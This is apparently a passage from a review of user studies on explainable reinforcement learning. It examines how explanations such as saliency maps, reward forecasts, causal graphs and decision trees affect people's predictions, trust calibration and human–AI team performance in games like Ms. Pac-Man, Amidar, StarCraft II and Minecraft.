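Towers and colleagues used the same game to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained one agent for each of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They included the last goal to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player. The 100 online participants each answered four questions for each kind of explanation. In each question, they saw a game state with an explanation and chose which of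 the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training episode | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

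If 100 people guessed every answer, about five would get at least three out of four right, which is the same as the result for the saliency maps.

The reward forecast's second place depends on one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life received −0.5 for every moment it stayed alive, while the other three agents received only positive rewards. A minus sign in the forecast was therefore enough to identify that goal, and participants identified it 50.5% of the time. Their average across all four goals was 34.9%, so they must have identified the other three only about 30% of the time, which is close to guessing.

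Many people missed even the minus sign. Someone who understood only the sign would always identify the losing agent and guess among three goals for the others, scoring 50% overall, well above the actual 34.9%. The clue also depended on how the researchers wrote the rewards. If they had rewarded the agent for losing a life instead of penalizing it for staying alive, the forecast would have had no minus sign.

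With descriptions of the next action, accuracy had a similar peak, at 46.5% for the goal of surviving, and was about 23% for the other three goals. But participants answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, although it was correct only 100 times. People who favour one answer will do well whenever it is right.

When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, participants most often answered that it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people considered important for a goal differed from those the network used.

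People were most accurate overall when shown similar training episodes, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for the goal of eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. For the goal of losing a life, though, accuracy was only about 45%, lower than with the reward forecast. The training episodes are videos, so viewers could watch the agent pursue its goal. The experiment had no group without explanations and no group that watched ordinary clips of the agent, so it can't show whether the search for a similar episode helped or whether any few seconds of play would have worked as well.

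### Feeling that one understands

The ratings in the table would have misled anyone who used them to choose an explanation. People felt they understood descriptions of the next action almost as well as training episodes, but they identified far fewer goals with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When they saw training episodes, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. When they saw descriptions of the next action, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right. With saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and 24% of those 188 were right.

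People may also prefer a format that helps them less. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people a simulated self-driving car on a highway. Each person saw the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a text, a simplified text or a short program. All four described the policy exactly. Participants watched short videos and predicted what the car would do next, first without the explanation and then with it. The score took their confidence into account:

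$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here *δ* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, *c* is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and *a* and *b* stand for after and before the explanation. If someone's confidence is always 0.6 and their correct answers rise from two to three out of four, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0, so the score is 1.2. Someone who gets all four wrong both times but becomes more confident gets a negative score.

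People rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. But those with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than those with the simplified text, and got about 1.3 more of the four questions right. The tree's advantage was smaller for people with little experience of computer science. The half of the participants who had first seen a video of the car crashing had a worse attitude to the system afterwards, but they predicted the car's behaviour just as well as the others.

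This study has two limits as evidence about deep RL. The policy was a small tree that a person had specified, so the explanation could contain all of it, which is impossible for a large network. The study also had no group that answered the second round of questions without an explanation, so practice may explain some of the improvement between rounds, though not the differences between formats.

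Explanations of other kinds of AI can also raise confidence without improving predictions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model, shown together with the data they described. Accuracy was 36% without this material and 39% with it, a difference that was not significant. Average confidence in wrong answers, however, rose from 3.46 to 3.90. The data alone raised confidence about as much as the data and explanations together.

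Conversely, Madumal and colleagues' participants predicted the StarCraft II agent better with explanations from the action influence model, but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. Baer and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings are still a common measure. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports high average agreement with the statement "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves", but this doesn't measure how many moves people predicted correctly.

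### Two studies with large gains

Singh and colleagues tested their world-model explanations by asking people why a robot had failed. In a simple game world, the robot tries to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, and the researchers had changed something in its surroundings. All 70 participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the robot had expected to see. All participants then chose the cause from four objects and four descriptions of what had happened to the object, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

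| What the researchers changed | Correct without pictures | Correct with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object that the task needs | 33% | 86% |
| Removed an object that the task needs | 42% | 84% |
| Blocked an object that the task needs | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object that the task does not need | 3% | 27% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

The pictures did not make people slower, and people who had them reported less mental effort.

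The researchers deliberately made the agents brittle by training each one in a world that never changed. Each agent's expected picture would therefore mostly show the original layout, and the participant only had to spot the difference. One of the four snapshots also came from the moment when the robot went wrong. A drone operator would have to find that moment in a long flight, and a drone trained in varied weather has no single expected view of the coast. But if the display worked for drones, the operator could compare a picture of a clear shoreline with the foggy camera image and see what the drone was missing.

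The second study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), concerns teams of robots in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its own surroundings. Nobody coordinates the team centrally, so the order of its tasks can vary. The study's explanations distinguish between what must happen before a task and what may need to happen. For example, two robots may need another task to be finished before theirs, but the records of past runs leave the order unclear.

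In one experiment, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 with an older method. In another, 21 people used explanations that answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions. For all three question types, the average gain over the older method was very large, at more than twice the standard deviation of the individual gains.

The researchers compared the new summary with a method designed for single agents, which they applied to each robot separately before combining the results. This method cannot express uncertainty about the order of tasks, and there was no group without explanations. The questions were also close to the content of the explanations. For example, one type of question was whether a certain task must always come before another, and the new summary listed rules about the order of tasks. The experiments show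 that people can find and use this information, which would help someone directing a rescue team, but not that people could predict what the robots would do in a situation the summary leaves out.

### Why some explanations worked

Some explanations may have worked because they showed the future. This probably helps when people can see the controller acting in that future, but they still have to interpret a row of expected rewards. Training episodes and reward forecasts, which both showed what was to come, took the first two places in the Ms. Pac-Man comparison, though the forecast ranked that high mostly because of a minus sign. The reward bars in the tank game also predicted future rewards, but they did not reliably improve predictions of the next attack. Explanations can also help without showing the future. Singh and colleagues' pictures showed what the world should have looked like before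 the action, and they produced one of the largest gains.

A simpler account fits the results better, which is that people gained more when the explanation contained more of the answer. Gains were large when participants could find the answer in a list of rules or by comparing two pictures. Madumal and colleagues' participants had to remember explanations and apply them to new clips, and their gain was moderate. In the tank game, people had to work out a general rule from explanations of earlier decisions, and they did not consistently improve. Saliency maps contained the least information about the agents' goals, and people who relied on them did no better than chance.

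An operator approving a route wants an explanation that contains the answer. But when people score well by reading the answer off the display, we learn little about how well they would predict the controller if the answer weren't there. These experiments also differ in their games, participants and questions, so the pattern is only suggestive. To test it properly, researchers could explain one controller in several ways and ask everyone both questions that the explanation answers and questions that require applying it to a new situation.

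Simple tasks may help too, but they are not enough. The tank task had only four quadrants to choose from, yet explanations did not consistently improve predictions. Tambwekar and Gombolay's policy fitted into a small tree, and Singh and colleagues' robot worked on a 15-by-15 grid. None of the experiments asked people to predict a controller as complicated as one that flies a real drone, so the gains may be smaller outside the laboratory.

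The choice of test situations also matters, because people can make correct predictions for the wrong reason. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. Someone who thinks the Pong agent follows the ball will correctly predict most of its moves until the opponent's paddle stops moving. A test for operators should therefore include situations in which the controller is known to fail. Singh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this with its last object, which the task did not require but without which the robot failed. Even when shown a picture of what the robot expected, only 27% of people found the cause.

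## Measuring trust and whether it is deserved

Operators have to decide whether to leave a controller in charge even when they cannot predict everything it will do, and that decision depends partly on trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if the controller deserves it, and an explanation that reveals a serious weakness should lower trust. Researchers often count a higher score on a trust questionnaire as a success, but a study also has to measure how well the controller performs.

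After discovering how brittle the Amidar agent was, the team behind it ran an experiment on trust. They built a display to show people when they could trust the agent, rather than to explain single moves. Druce and colleagues wrote up the results in 2019 and posted them in 2021. Their paper includes all the trust and acceptance questions, so readers can check what the ratings mean.

### A display for a brittle agent

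The main graph on the display follows two numbers through the game. One is the *value estimate error* (VEE), which compares the rewards that the network expects with those that actually arrive:

$$VEE = \sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \left| Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) \right|$$

*N* is the current time step, *Q* is the network's estimate at each step, and *V* is the discounted reward the agent actually collects from that step to the end of the game.

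Suppose the drone has three moves left, with estimates of 14.3, 17 and 20 as in the no-fly zone example. If it reaches the target, the estimates are right and the VEE is 0. If a gust makes it miss on the last move and the flight ends there, that move earns −1 instead of 20. Working backwards with a discount factor of 0.9 gives actual values of −2.71, −1.9 and −1. The three estimates are too high by 17.01, 18.9 and 21, so the VEE is 56.91.

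An operator would want to see that number before the first of the three moves, but at that point nobody knows whether the drone will miss. The team had to run each game to its end to draw the graph. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is impossible in real time, and suggest using only the rewards received so far. The operator would then learn of errors only after the network had made them, which may be too late.

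A low VEE also doesn't mean that the agent plays well. If the drone's network predicts a miss and the drone misses, the VEE is 0. The VEE also tends to shrink as the game nears its end, even if the estimates get no better, because the formula adds up the errors over all the remaining steps.

The other number is the *distance to the nearest training sample* (DNTS):

$$DNTS(s_N) = \min_{s^* \in \mathcal{S}} \left\lVert F(s^*) - F(s_N) \right\rVert_2^2$$

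*F* turns a game state into the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and 𝒮 is the set of stored training states. If the present state gives (2, 5) and the only training states give (2, 4) and (6, 5), the squared distances are 1 and 16, so the DNTS is the smaller one, 1. Druce and colleagues compare these numbers instead of pixels because pixel differences are a poor guide to what has changed in the game. Moving the player's figure one step changes about as many pixels as moving it across the board.

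Software can calculate this distance during play if someone has kept the training states. But the distance depends on which features the network has learned to detect. If the drone's network hardly responds to fog, the distance between a foggy coast and a clear one will be small. The distance also has no natural unit, so the operator needs to know what counts as far.

Druce and colleagues want people to read the two numbers together. A low error close to the training data may only mean that the agent has memorised the situation, whereas a low error far from it suggests that the agent can cope with something new. Short comments beside the graph explain the numbers to the user. The team kept part of this idea in its later StarCraft II display, where a "Confidence" plot shows how well the AI is predicting its own performance, according to the team's retrospective on the programme.

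A separate "what if" panel shows how the agent would do if a vertical line were added, a segment were filled in or the player were moved. A green border means that the agent would earn more than 75% of its average reward in unchanged games, and a red border means that it would earn less.

This may be the most useful part of the display for an operator, because it gives test results in advance and requires no knowledge of neural networks. But the borders only show whether the score fell past a threshold. An agent that drops from 400 points to 290 gets the same red border as one that drops to 20, and an agent that plays badly on every board gets three green borders. The panel also omits a test with an enemy removed, although the team had noticed that removing just one made the agent perform significantly worse.

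### Eighteen people and their ratings

The study had 18 participants. One group saw the full display, and the other saw a simple interface without explanations. Participants watched videos of three agents: one trained on the normal board, one trained on boards with random extra ladders and one trained with random starting positions. After filling in the questionnaires, they looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each agent would do.

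| Average rating (1–5) | With explanations | Without explanations | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | *t* = 1.71, *p* = .058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | *t* = 2.72, *p* = .03 |

The group with explanations predicted performance only slightly better, and Druce and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

According to the paper's abstract, the explanations produced a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance. But the difference in trust was not significant by the usual standard of *p* < .05, as reported in the results section.

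The p-value of .058 overstates the evidence that explanations raise trust. Given the 10 degrees of freedom that the paper reports, it comes from a one-sided test, which considers only whether trust rises. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, gives about .12. It is more appropriate here because a display that exposes an agent's weaknesses could easily lower trust. The paper also doesn't explain why it reports 10 degrees of freedom, when a standard test on 18 people has 16. Some data may have been missing, or the team may have corrected for unequal variation. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't show that explanations leave trust unchanged.

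The groups also differed in their training, not only in the display. The explanation group had about 15 minutes of training with many examples, while the other group had less than five minutes. The extra time with the researchers may by itself have raised the explanation group's ratings. Participants attended in groups of up to four, all with the same interface, so one person's question or remark could have influenced the others. A fairer comparison would have given the second group 15 minutes of training on the agents without the display.

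### What the questions asked

The difference in acceptance was significant, but the statements participants rated have little to do with accepting the agent. Three of the four are about whether the interface helps a person understand how the agent will perform in different game conditions, and the fourth is about whether the interface is easy to use. The simple interface offered no help with game conditions, so people were right to rate it low. The team also told participants to judge whether each agent should be accepted as useful, but the paper does not report those judgements.

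The trust questionnaire has a similar problem. Two of its eight statements are about the interface. Several others are about the person's own understanding, such as whether they can predict the agent or tell when to trust it. Only two are directly about whether the agent is reliable and plays well.

Someone who has correctly learned that the agent is brittle could therefore get a high trust score. Suppose this person strongly disagrees that the agent is reliable and that it performs well (1 point each), but strongly agrees that they understand the agent, know when to trust it, benefit from the interface and can trust the interface (5 points each). If they also agree that the agent is easy to follow and predictable (4 points each), their average score is 3.75, higher than the explanation group's average of 3.32. Because the paper gives only the average for all eight statements, readers can't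 tell whether the explanations raised people's opinion of the agent, of the interface or of themselves.

All the statements were also positive, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have seemed trusting. Standard questionnaires avoid this by including negative statements. The most widely used one has seven statements about trust and five about distrust, and its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted separate scales for trust and distrust much better than a single scale.

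Measuring trust and distrust separately suits operators, who may trust the drone to find its target but distrust it near the coast in fog. A single average would show only moderate trust and hide both of these sensible opinions. A good explanation should also produce distrust when the controller is poor. Yet Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human–AI interaction measure distrust. They also warn against the common practices of rewording a tested questionnaire or writing a new one without checking that the result measures trust.

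The robot experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how hard a trust score can be to interpret. People who saw the generated pictures reported more trust than those who did not, even though the robot was designed to be brittle and they had only seen it fail or work inefficiently. The questionnaire has eight statements, one of them negative ("I am wary of the tool"). Some people may have taken "the tool" to mean the error report with its helpful pictures, which it would have been reasonable to trust more.

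Across AI, explanations and trust are only weakly related. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which means differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The studies cover many kinds of AI, mostly outside reinforcement learning, and 60 of them measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. Even a much stronger correlation would not show whether the trust was deserved.

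### When more trust helps

Suppose an operator decides, for each of 100 episodes of a task, whether to delegate it to a controller. The controller succeeds 95% of the time in the 70 ordinary episodes, but only 20% of the time in the other 30, when something unusual happens. The operator succeeds 70% of the time in both kinds of episode.

| What the operator delegates | Ordinary episodes delegated | Unusual episodes delegated | Expected successes |
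|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all episodes | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71.25 |
| 80% of all episodes | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 72 |
| 90% of ordinary and 20% of unusual episodes | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 82.75 |

If an explanation only makes the operator more trusting, and delegation rises from 50% to 80% in both kinds of episode, the operator gains less than one success per 100 episodes. If it teaches the operator to tell the two kinds apart, the operator gains 11.5 successes per 100 episodes and delegates 69 of them instead of 80.

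The reason is that a delegated episode helps in one situation and hurts in the other. Working alone, the operator would succeed 70 times. Each ordinary episode given to the controller adds 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 successes, and each unusual one subtracts 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50:

$$\text{successes} = 70 + 0.25\,D_{\text{ordinary}} - 0.50\,D_{\text{unusual}}$$

*D* is the number of episodes of each kind that the operator delegates. For the last row of the table, this gives 70 + 15.75 − 3 = 82.75.

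Neither an average trust rating nor a total count of delegated episodes would show which operator did better, as with the drone on calm and gusty days. The test must also include unusual episodes, because delegating more always helps in ordinary ones.

### Giving people a choice

A better study would let people choose whether to rely on the controller and check whether they choose well. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, sets out what this requires. The task needs a measurable result, and people must be free not to rely on the machine and have something to lose by trusting it wrongly. The researchers must also vary how trustworthy the machine is, for example by adding random errors to one version. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an increase in trust was an improvement.

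The Amidar study had three agents with different training, but its questions referred to a single "Automated Game Player", so the ratings could not show whether people trusted the right one. Participants also had nothing at stake in how well the agents played. In their Ms. Pac-Man experiment, Huber and colleagues came closer to measuring whether trust was deserved by having people choose the better of two agents. Miller also describes a design in which people choose whether to use the agent or do the task themselves before seeing what the agent would do, which is closer to an operator's decision. Bonuses or game points can provide some risk, although Miller warns against applying the results to decisions with much higher stakes.

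Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that ratings alone are not enough. They recommend measuring what people do and including a group that sees no explanations. They would keep the ratings for comparison, because someone with a strong but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who has seen no explanation.

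*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) illustrates why behaviour is worth measuring. In this online experiment by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, operators could switch between steering a robot across a grid remotely and letting it drive itself. Some operators first received a report of the robot's own estimate of how well it would do. The researchers measured trust by how the operators divided control. With the report, operators matched this division more closely to the robot's ability and performance improved, but self-reported trust rose only slightly. If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they might have concluded that the report had little value.

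### Did the update help?

Trust can also become misplaced when a controller changes. If developers retrain a drone after operators complain, the operators may assume that the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell when an update has made an agent worse.

Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. People marked the moves they disagreed with and entered better ones. The software had a set of six PPO policies, each trained with different preferences, and offered the available alternative that agreed most with the participant's corrections, without retraining the agent. Participants went through this five times.

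The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups. The control group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update. One group saw them on the board where participants had just made their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most, which was called a "salient-contrast" demonstration.

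The salient-contrast group was best at choosing the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. It did especially well when the new policy was not an improvement, choosing correctly 72.7% of the time. In those cases, the group that saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Watching the agent fix the mistakes they had pointed out seems to have convinced people in this group that it had improved in general. They were more likely than the salient-contrast group to judge correctly that it had improved on that board.

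The difference between 72.7% and 42.0% is large, but the evidence for it is a little weaker than the reported *p* = .0002 suggests, because the analysis appears to treat several choices by the same person as independent.

It would also be hard to use this method outside the experiment. To find the board with the biggest difference, the software needs each policy's score on every board. With those scores, it could simply report which policy has the higher average. The board with the biggest difference can also be unrepresentative. A policy that gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the last is better overall, but the demonstration would show only the loss. The method makes most sense when software can find where two policies behave differently but only a person can judge which behaviour is better.

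After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or their agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. This choice is much closer to reliance than a questionnaire answer. The salient-contrast group delegated most often. It delegated significantly more than the random-board group (*p* = .02), but not significantly more than the familiar-board group (*p* = .068) or the control group (*p* = .078), even though all three tests were one-sided.

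More delegation is not necessarily better in this experiment, because many people may have been better players than their agents. The researchers had deliberately made the agents' mistakes easy to spot, and in every group people rated their agents below themselves on average. Who delegated is more informative than how many did. In the salient-contrast group, people who handed over control had better agents than those who did not (*p* = .006), while the other groups showed no such difference. This suggests that the salient-contrast demonstrations helped people recognise a good agent, as calibrated trust requires. To show that people delegated correctly, Solomon and colleagues would also have had to compare each agent's score with what its owner would have scored.

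Despite these differences, people were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, averaging 4.98 with the familiar board and 4.90 with salient contrast. They agreed more strongly that the familiar board helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06, against 4.55 for salient contrast). They were probably right, but the familiar board did not help them notice that the agent was no better elsewhere.

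### Eight experts and a causal graph

Some studies still measure trust by asking users for ratings. *CausalXRL*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, provides graphs of how the numbers of different units affect one another in a strategy game. Eight experienced players who tried the system gave it average ratings of 4.38 out of 5 for confidence, 4.00 for predictability and 4.75 for reliability, which the paper describes as a strong level of trust.

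The statements behind these averages are about the explanations, not the agents. The "reliable" statement, for instance, is that the explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies, so a player could give it 5 points while thinking those strategies were hopeless. Players gave no trust ratings for another type of explanation or for no explanation, so we can't tell whether the graphs raised trust.

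Even if the numbers are treated as ratings of the explanations, they do not show whether the trust was deserved. In a smaller version of the game, the causal models predicted the agent's actions correctly 86% of the time, but it is unclear whether 4.75 out of 5 is too much or too little trust in a model with that accuracy. If the experts had instead estimated the percentage of correct predictions, the researchers could have compared their estimates with the measured accuracy.

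The study did include a small prediction test, in which the experts answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the causal model and 4 of 8 when they could instead look at earlier game states and a list of important features. If each expert answered one question in each condition, as these totals suggest, four did better with the causal model and none did worse. A split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. The paper fairly describes its results as exploratory and notes that the study was too small for statistical comparisons. The results justify a larger study, preferably one in which the experts can hand over some of their units to agents of different quality.

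### Telling people about the limits

The "what if" panel in Amidar relied on the idea that people will trust a system more appropriately if they know where it fails. The best recent test of this idea comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that classifies pictures of skin lesions. Before they started, some people saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. Another group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result. Everyone then rated 15 predictions, each shown with a saliency map and a reliability score.

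The warning unexpectedly raised trust a little. People who received it rated their trust in the predictions about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who had seen no examples, perhaps because the openness reassured them. The effect appeared in ratings of single predictions, but it disappeared from a general questionnaire about the system once the researchers had allowed for differences between the groups. Asking about individual cases therefore seems to be a more sensitive method, and it suits operators, who have to decide case by case.

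Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the system's actual performance. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained far more of the variation in this gap than the warning did, and the researchers conclude that people were noticing differences in quality. This result alone doesn't show that, because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70. The sets explained about 31% of the variation in the gap on average, but only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

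Participants also had trouble separating the concepts. For each prediction, they rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Asking about trust and expected accuracy side by side will probably not show whether people can tell them apart.

Calibration did not seem to improve with experience over the 15 cases, but only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants never found out when the system was wrong. Drone operators get at least some feedback, because they see whether the aircraft reaches its target.

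## Testing whether human and controller do better together

An operator may predict the drone well, trust it about as much as it deserves, and still complete fewer missions with it than without it. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the results of the human alone, the controller alone, the two together without explanations, and the two together with explanations. Suppose the results for 100 missions are as follows:

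| Who flies | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80 |
| Drone alone | 77 |
| Both, without explanations | 72 |
| Both, with explanations | 78 |

The last two rows show that explanations add six missions, but the employer would still do better to leave the drone's controller switched off. A study that compared only those two rows would miss this. The operator and controller together can do worse than either alone if the operator takes over at the wrong moments.

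People also improve with practice. Suppose a group completes 70 missions without explanations and 78 in a later session with them, while a control group that never sees an explanation improves from 70 to 76. The explanations then account for only two of the eight extra missions:

$$(78 - 70) - (76 - 70) = 2$$

The control group should also study the same replays for as long as the first group, but without explanations, to avoid the unequal training that weakened the Amidar trust study.

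Alternatively, each participant can work under every condition in a random order, which spreads the benefit of practice evenly across conditions. This takes fewer people, but what they learn from an explanation carries over to later rounds without one.

### Handing over a squad

The most encouraging result for a deep RL agent comes from the DARPA team that had struggled with Amidar. Druce and colleagues used a small StarCraft II game to test CAMEL, their display that explains an agent's actions in a replay. Two squads of five marines defend a base against three enemies, which appear around the map's edges with different amounts of health. The player can command both squads or hand one to the AI. Each surviving marine earns 20 points and the base's supply depot earns up to 100, so a perfect score is 300. The team wanted a task that would divide a player's attention, to make a good AI partner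 useful.

The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. They first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its recorded games. An experimenter introduced the display and had them read explanations aloud and interpret them before exploring it freely. The team planned to give each player about an hour with the display. Its first teamwork scenario had been too complex, because an hour was not enough to explain the many strategies an AI would have needed.

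According to the software documentation, XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the causal model behind the explanations learned from several hundred episodes and was over 99% accurate on held-out test data.

After studying the explanations, players understood the AI better, made better choices about when to use it and scored more points. Some also learned to prevent its failures. For example, one AI failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this rule could position their own squad to draw enemies out of that quadrant, and the researchers often saw them do so. An operator who knows that a drone fails in fog can similarly route it around the fog instead of taking over once it is inside.

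The size of these benefits is unclear. Druce and colleagues do not report the number of participants or effect sizes, and they refer to a fuller account elsewhere. *CAMEL*, a summary by Charles River Analytics, the company that led the project, reports that the evaluation supported all the major hypotheses but gives no numbers.

Druce and colleagues also describe no control group, and everyone went through the stages in the same order. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement when players had no explanations, which is some evidence that practice did not cause the improvement seen with explanations. But players first worked with the AI in the second stage, and learning to work with an unreliable partner could have offset their gains from practising the game. By the third stage they knew both the game and the AI. They had also examined replays, with an experimenter's help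 and clear examples of good and bad behaviour. A group that studied the same replays without the causal explanations might have improved too.

### Explanations that players rejected

Some players held on to wrong ideas about the AI even after seeing correct explanations. Druce and colleagues call these mental models "impressively wrong" and describe three kinds.

Several players decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. The researchers had deliberately made it perform badly in about a third of the waves of enemies, whereas the AI in commercial games nearly always does what players expect. The team found during pilot tests that it had to tell people in advance what to expect, but the problem persisted.

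Other players complained that the explanations "made no sense", because they could not imagine a person failing in that way. Some understood a correct explanation and rejected it anyway. This is a serious problem for explanations of deep RL, because the failures an operator most needs to know about are often ones no person would make. For example, a boxing agent losing when someone colours its figure red makes no more sense than a marine squad failing when it has an odd number of marines.

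Many players also explained the AI's behavior in human terms. "It is scared of the big enemies," one said. When the AI followed a simple rule, such as attacking the nearest enemy, some players attributed elaborate goals and tactics to it. Such explanations can lead to bad decisions. Someone who thinks the AI is afraid of large enemies will take over when one appears, even if the AI actually fails when there is an odd number of marines.

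Druce and colleagues report that examples contrasting good and bad behaviour, each explained consistently in the language of the game, helped correct these ideas. They did not test the examples separately from the tutorial and the reading aloud, so it is unclear which part of the training a drone operator would need.

### Failures that someone planted

The AI's failures in the CAMEL study came from rules that the researchers had added. When a rule's conditions were met, the AI stopped attacking and only moved towards the enemy. Planting failures lets researchers check whether players have learned the true explanation, because they already know it. It also guarantees that a short, true explanation exists, such as the rule about the quadrant and the marines, which fits in one sentence.

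A policy whose brittleness was not planted may have no such rule, as the same team had found with Amidar. The planted rules also suited the causal model, which can report only conditions its designers listed. The rules used position, health and the number of units, which designers would naturally list for StarCraft II.

Planting frequent failures also makes explanations more valuable. Suppose that handing over a squad adds 60 points in a wave when the AI works and costs 90 when it fails:

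| How often the AI fails | Average gain from always handing over | Average gain from handing over only when it works | Value of knowing when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wave in 3 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 wave in 30 | 55 | 58 | 3 |

A perfect explanation would raise the average score ten times as much in the first case as it would when failures are rare. Explaining rare failures may still be worthwhile if a single one is disastrous, but they are also harder for players to find in a replay and more likely to be missing from the causal model.

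The CAMEL result therefore suggests that people can use a true, simple explanation of a frequent failure, although some participants refused to believe it. The study does not show that the method would find such an explanation for an ordinary deep RL controller.

### Reading while working

CAMEL's players could study explanations without an enemy attacking them. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that people read while doing the task. Participants built a house in Minecraft, a game of collecting materials and placing blocks, with an AI partner that could gather and craft materials but not build. The researchers designed the partner's policy by hand as a set of small decision trees, so the study tests how people use explanations, not how well anyone can explain a deep RL policy.

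One display showed a short phrase about the AI's current choice, and another showed the AI's decision tree with the active branch highlighted. In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and another ten or so without either. Every two minutes, the game disappeared and they answered questions about it. Both displays helped people understand how the AI made decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its behaviour. Neither display helped them notice what was happening in the game, probably because they could already see both players' views.

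The tree was therefore the better explanation by the usual test of understanding. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house themselves. Each built it first alone, then three times with the AI, once under each display condition, in random order. The researchers used the solo building times to divide them into 13 slower players ("novices") and 17 faster ones ("experts").

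Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Experts who also saw the AI's guesses about what they were doing were slower than those who saw only how the AI chose its own actions. Yet people in general rated the AI as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see the tree. Someone choosing a display from these ratings alone would have picked the tree, even though it did not make novices significantly faster and was part of what slowed experts down.

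Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts had little to gain because the AI already behaved much as they expected. The researchers had adjusted it in a pilot study to make it cooperative, so the display had no dangerous failure to reveal. If the AI failed as often as CAMEL's, the display might be worth even an expert's time. The researchers based the division into novices and experts on the data, not the original design, and the groups were small, so the difference between them needs another test.

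Because the order was random and all three rounds used the same AI, someone who saw the tree in the first round could use that knowledge in a later round without explanations. That would make the tree look less useful than it was. However, the researchers told participants that they were playing with three different agents, which would have discouraged them from carrying over what they had learned.

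*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) repeated the idea with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The task was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver as many soups as they can. One part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The chosen subtask is itself a short explanation from the controller, so nobody has to build a separate model to produce one.

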